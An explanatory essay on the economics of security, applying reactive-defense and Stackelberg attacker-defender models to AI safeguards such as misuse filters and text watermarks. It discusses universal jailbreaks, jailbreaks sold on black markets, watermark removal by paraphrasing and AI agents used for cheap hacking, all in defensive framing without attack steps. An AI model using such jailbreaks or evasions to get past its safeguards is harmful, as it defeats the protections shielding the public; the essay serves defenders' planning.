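Most people already reason this way about their homes. A burglar can get past an ordinary front-door lock, yet few people buy a much better one. In the abstract of a talk also called *Computer Security in the Real World*, Lampson describes the usual arrangement as "good enough locks" together with police who are good enough to keep burglary unprofitable.

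In *Providing Security With Insecure Systems*, Odlyzko (2010) makes a similar point about faxed signatures. They are easy to forge, but businesses kept using them because a single forgery could seldom do serious harm. A faxed contract usually came with meetings, phone calls and bank transfers, which a forger would also have had to fake.

### Letting attackers show where to defend

The argument assumes that defenders know where attacks are likely. When they don't, they may be able to find out by waiting. *The Iterated Weakest Link* suggests that allowing some attacks to succeed may be rational, because the alternative is to spend too much in advance.

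*A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) proves a result that supports this. In its model, a defender divides a fixed budget among the routes into a system, and money spent on a route makes it more expensive to attack. After each attack, the defender moves some of the budget towards the routes the attacker used. Over many attacks, the attacker's average profit ends up no higher than it would be against the best fixed division of the budget, even one chosen by a planner who knows the whole system.

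The reactive defender can also do much better than a planner who doesn't know what attackers want. Suppose 100 routes look alike but only one leads to anything valuable. The planner spreads the budget evenly, so only 1 percent of it protects that route, while the reactive defender learns from the attacks which route to protect.

However, the guarantee is useful only after many attacks, so the defender has to survive long enough to learn from them. With 100 routes that are equally hard to defend, the attacker's extra profit per attack is at most about 5 percent of the defense budget after 1,000 attacks. After ten attacks, the limit is slightly more than the whole budget, so it guarantees nothing.

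### Where the argument fails

Barth and colleagues accept that reacting is a poor defense against catastrophic attacks, because there is no "next round" in which to use what the defender learned. Odlyzko made a related concession in a later interview with Communications of the ACM. He said that companies that lost large databases of personal information had not considered the risk important enough to justify strong security, and now saw that they were wrong.

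Supporters can reply that they meant only losses a defender can survive. That narrower argument is defensible, but it doesn't apply to a filter that guards against biological weapons. Even if an attack is unlikely, the expected harm can still be large. If attackers have a one-in-1,000 chance of breaking a filter each year and a break would do $10 billion of damage, the expected harm is $10 million a year.

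House locks are also a poor comparison when people can copy an attack. A burglar who can open one lock must still travel to each house, whereas one person can post a jailbreak for everyone to use. The reply is that a defender can distribute a repair just as widely. An article on the *weakest link fallacy* describes card readers that regularly receive a list of card numbers to reject, so a criminal can reuse a fraudulent card only briefly. Herley adds that scalable attacks are hard to hide because they reach so many people.

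Fixing a safeguard after someone breaks it works for a chatbot that runs on the company's own computers, if the company notices the jailbreak and its fix also stops reworded versions. It doesn't work for a downloaded model, which the developer can't update, or for a text watermark, which anyone can remove by paraphrasing the text without the company finding out.

Attackers' incentives may change faster than defenses can. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that defenders have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. An AI agent can try thousands of neglected targets and make a profit by succeeding against only a few.

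In a 2025 paper on the economics of exploits, Carlini and colleagues found that searching half a million emails for secrets cost $60 to $100 with a language model and $1.50 with a conventional tool, but the model found about twice as many passwords and raised fewer false alarms. They also noted that GPT-4o mini did the task more precisely than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. An attack that is too expensive today may therefore become affordable without any new discovery.

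Zhuo and colleagues consider the objection that criminals may be slow to adopt unreliable tools, and answer that early phishing kits were unreliable too but still made money. The history of Mac malware suggests that the delay can last for years, but the second RSA record of September 2026 came only 16 days after the first. A delay helps defenders only if they are tracking the cost of attacks and can act before the delay ends.

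Finally, regulators and the public may mistake a weak measure for a strong one. Lampson observed that people who have suffered little damage conclude that they need little security, and a record with few incidents can mislead a regulator in the same way. Text watermarks are the disputed example, because European law requires providers to mark AI text and readers may assume that unmarked text is human. One remedy is for companies to describe their safeguards honestly, as Anthropic did when it said that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark. A regulator can read such a statement and ask for test results, but most people who come across the text will never see the statement.

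### How much defense makes an attacker give up

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) treats attackers' indifference as something a defender can partly bring about. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the other sees it before responding. The defender first chooses how quickly to find flaws and repair break-ins, and the attacker then decides how hard to search.

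Both sides race to find the same flaw. The defender finds it at rate m and, if the attacker gets there first, repairs the break-in at rate μ, which takes a time of 1/μ on average. The attacker chooses an amount of effort a, pays c for each unit of it, and finds the flaw at rate ra. The attacker then earns v per unit of time until the repair. The expected profit is

(v / μ) × ra / (ra + m) − ca

The fraction ra / (ra + m) is the chance that the attacker wins the race, and v / μ is the average gain from winning. When a is very small, the fraction is about ra / m, so each unit of effort brings in about vr / (mμ). If this is no more than c, even the first unit of effort doesn't pay, and further units bring in less. The attacker therefore gives up when

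mμ ≥ θ, where θ = vr / c

If the defender falls short of this, the attacker's most profitable effort is

a* = (√(θm / μ) − m) / r

Suppose time is measured in months, v is $100 a month, r is 0.5 and c is $10, so θ is 5. If m and μ are both 2, the defender takes about 15 days to find a flaw and another 15 to repair a break-in. Then mμ is 4, just too far below θ to deter the attacker. The attacker's most profitable effort is about 0.5 units, with an expected profit of 56 cents. Repairing break-ins in 12 days instead of 15 would deter the attacker. But if new tools cut c to $1, θ rises to 50 and the most profitable effort rises to about 10 units.

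| Cost of effort, c | Discovery rate, m | Repair rate, μ | Attacker's best effort | Chance of a break-in | Average time broken, per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 11% | 1.6 days |
| $1 | 2 | 2 | 10.1 | 72% | 10.8 days |
| $1 | 6.25 | 2 | 12.5 | 50% | 7.5 days |
| $1 | 2 | 6.25 | 4 | 50% | 2.4 days |
| $1 | 2 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0 days |

Once attacks become easier, speeding up either discovery or repair by the same factor gives the same chance of a break-in, but faster repair leaves the system broken for a third as long. With faster discovery, the attacker also tries harder but succeeds less often, so more attempts don't necessarily mean the defense is getting worse.

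Deterrence may cost more than it saves. If the repair rate is fixed, full deterrence is worth buying only if raising m by one costs at most L / (2θ), where L is the defender's loss for each month the system stays broken. If L is $1,000, that limit is $100 when θ is 5 and $10 when θ is 50. As attacks become cheaper, the defender therefore needs more protection to deter them, but full deterrence is less likely to be worth the price.

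### What the model leaves out

Majumdar and Chavan chose illustrative values for their experiments (v = 4, r = 1 and, in most cases, c = 1) and did not calibrate them to real attacks. The formula is therefore better for judging whether a change would encourage or discourage an attacker than for predicting whether an attacker will appear.

This analysis assumes that the attacker knows how good the defenses are and pays for the whole effort in advance. Someone who doesn't know how quickly a company repairs its filter may attack anyway, lose money and still do harm. The profit formula also leaves out the risk of punishment, which makes attackers easier to deter. It considers only one attacker, so if many people can share a jailbreak, v has to include its value to all of them.

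The assumption that an attacker earns v per unit of time fits a criminal who rents out access to a hijacked account. It doesn't fit someone who needs one dangerous answer, because repairing the flaw the next day doesn't take the answer back. If the attacker gains a fixed amount V at the moment of success, the repair rate drops out and the condition becomes m ≥ Vr / c. The defender can then help only by finding the flaw before the attacker does.

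For attackers who want fame, revenge or a military advantage, v would have to include the monetary value they place on those aims, which nobody can estimate well. A government that badly wants what a safeguard protects may have a v so high that no affordable defense reaches θ. A defender who counts only attackers' financial gain will set θ too low and may conclude that attackers have given up when they haven't.

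### Conditions for reasonable reliance

Relying on attackers' indifference is reasonable when the harm from a break is limited and reversible, because the defender can recover and learn from the mistake. Developers can sometimes design systems this way. Odlyzko's example is electronic voting with a paper record, which lets officials check the count afterwards. Similarly, an AI agent could keep deleted files for a month, or hold large payments for a day so that the user can cancel them.

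The defender also has to be able to detect successful attacks. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who keeps testing after release, watches social media, pays for reports of jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets once the price falls to what a novice might spend. A falling price is a useful warning because it appears before many people have used the attacks.

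The developer has to be able to repair a broken safeguard before the break leads to serious harm. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak against a model that could help novices with a long and difficult project. The risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a one-month deadline for repairs was short enough. They warn that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do great harm within days. They also assume that the jailbreak doesn't attract more people to try, which is optimistic if the jailbreak makes the news.

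How quickly a developer can repair a safeguard depends partly on how many weaknesses each fix covers. Suppose a filter has 1,000 weaknesses in ten equal families, and each test hits one of the 1,000 at random. According to a formula from Majumdar and Chavan, clearing them all takes about 7,500 tests on average if the developer fixes only the weakness found, and about 29 if the developer fixes its whole family each time. Both figures assume that later updates never undo a repair, so the developer has to keep retesting old attacks to check that the repairs still hold.

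A replacement should be ready before the safeguard fails, because a company can't design and test a good one during an attack. Clymer and colleagues give an example in which the last resort is to restrict access to the model, and they recommend practising the response beforehand. Restricting access also hurts paying customers, so a company that hasn't decided in advance when to do it will be tempted to wait.

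The last condition is that the company honestly describes what the safeguard does and whom it stops. For example, it might say that its filter stops casual misuse, that its testers got past it in five hours, and that it can put a stronger one in place within a week. A regulator could check each part of that statement. A bank considering the same filter to protect customers' accounts would know to look for something stronger.
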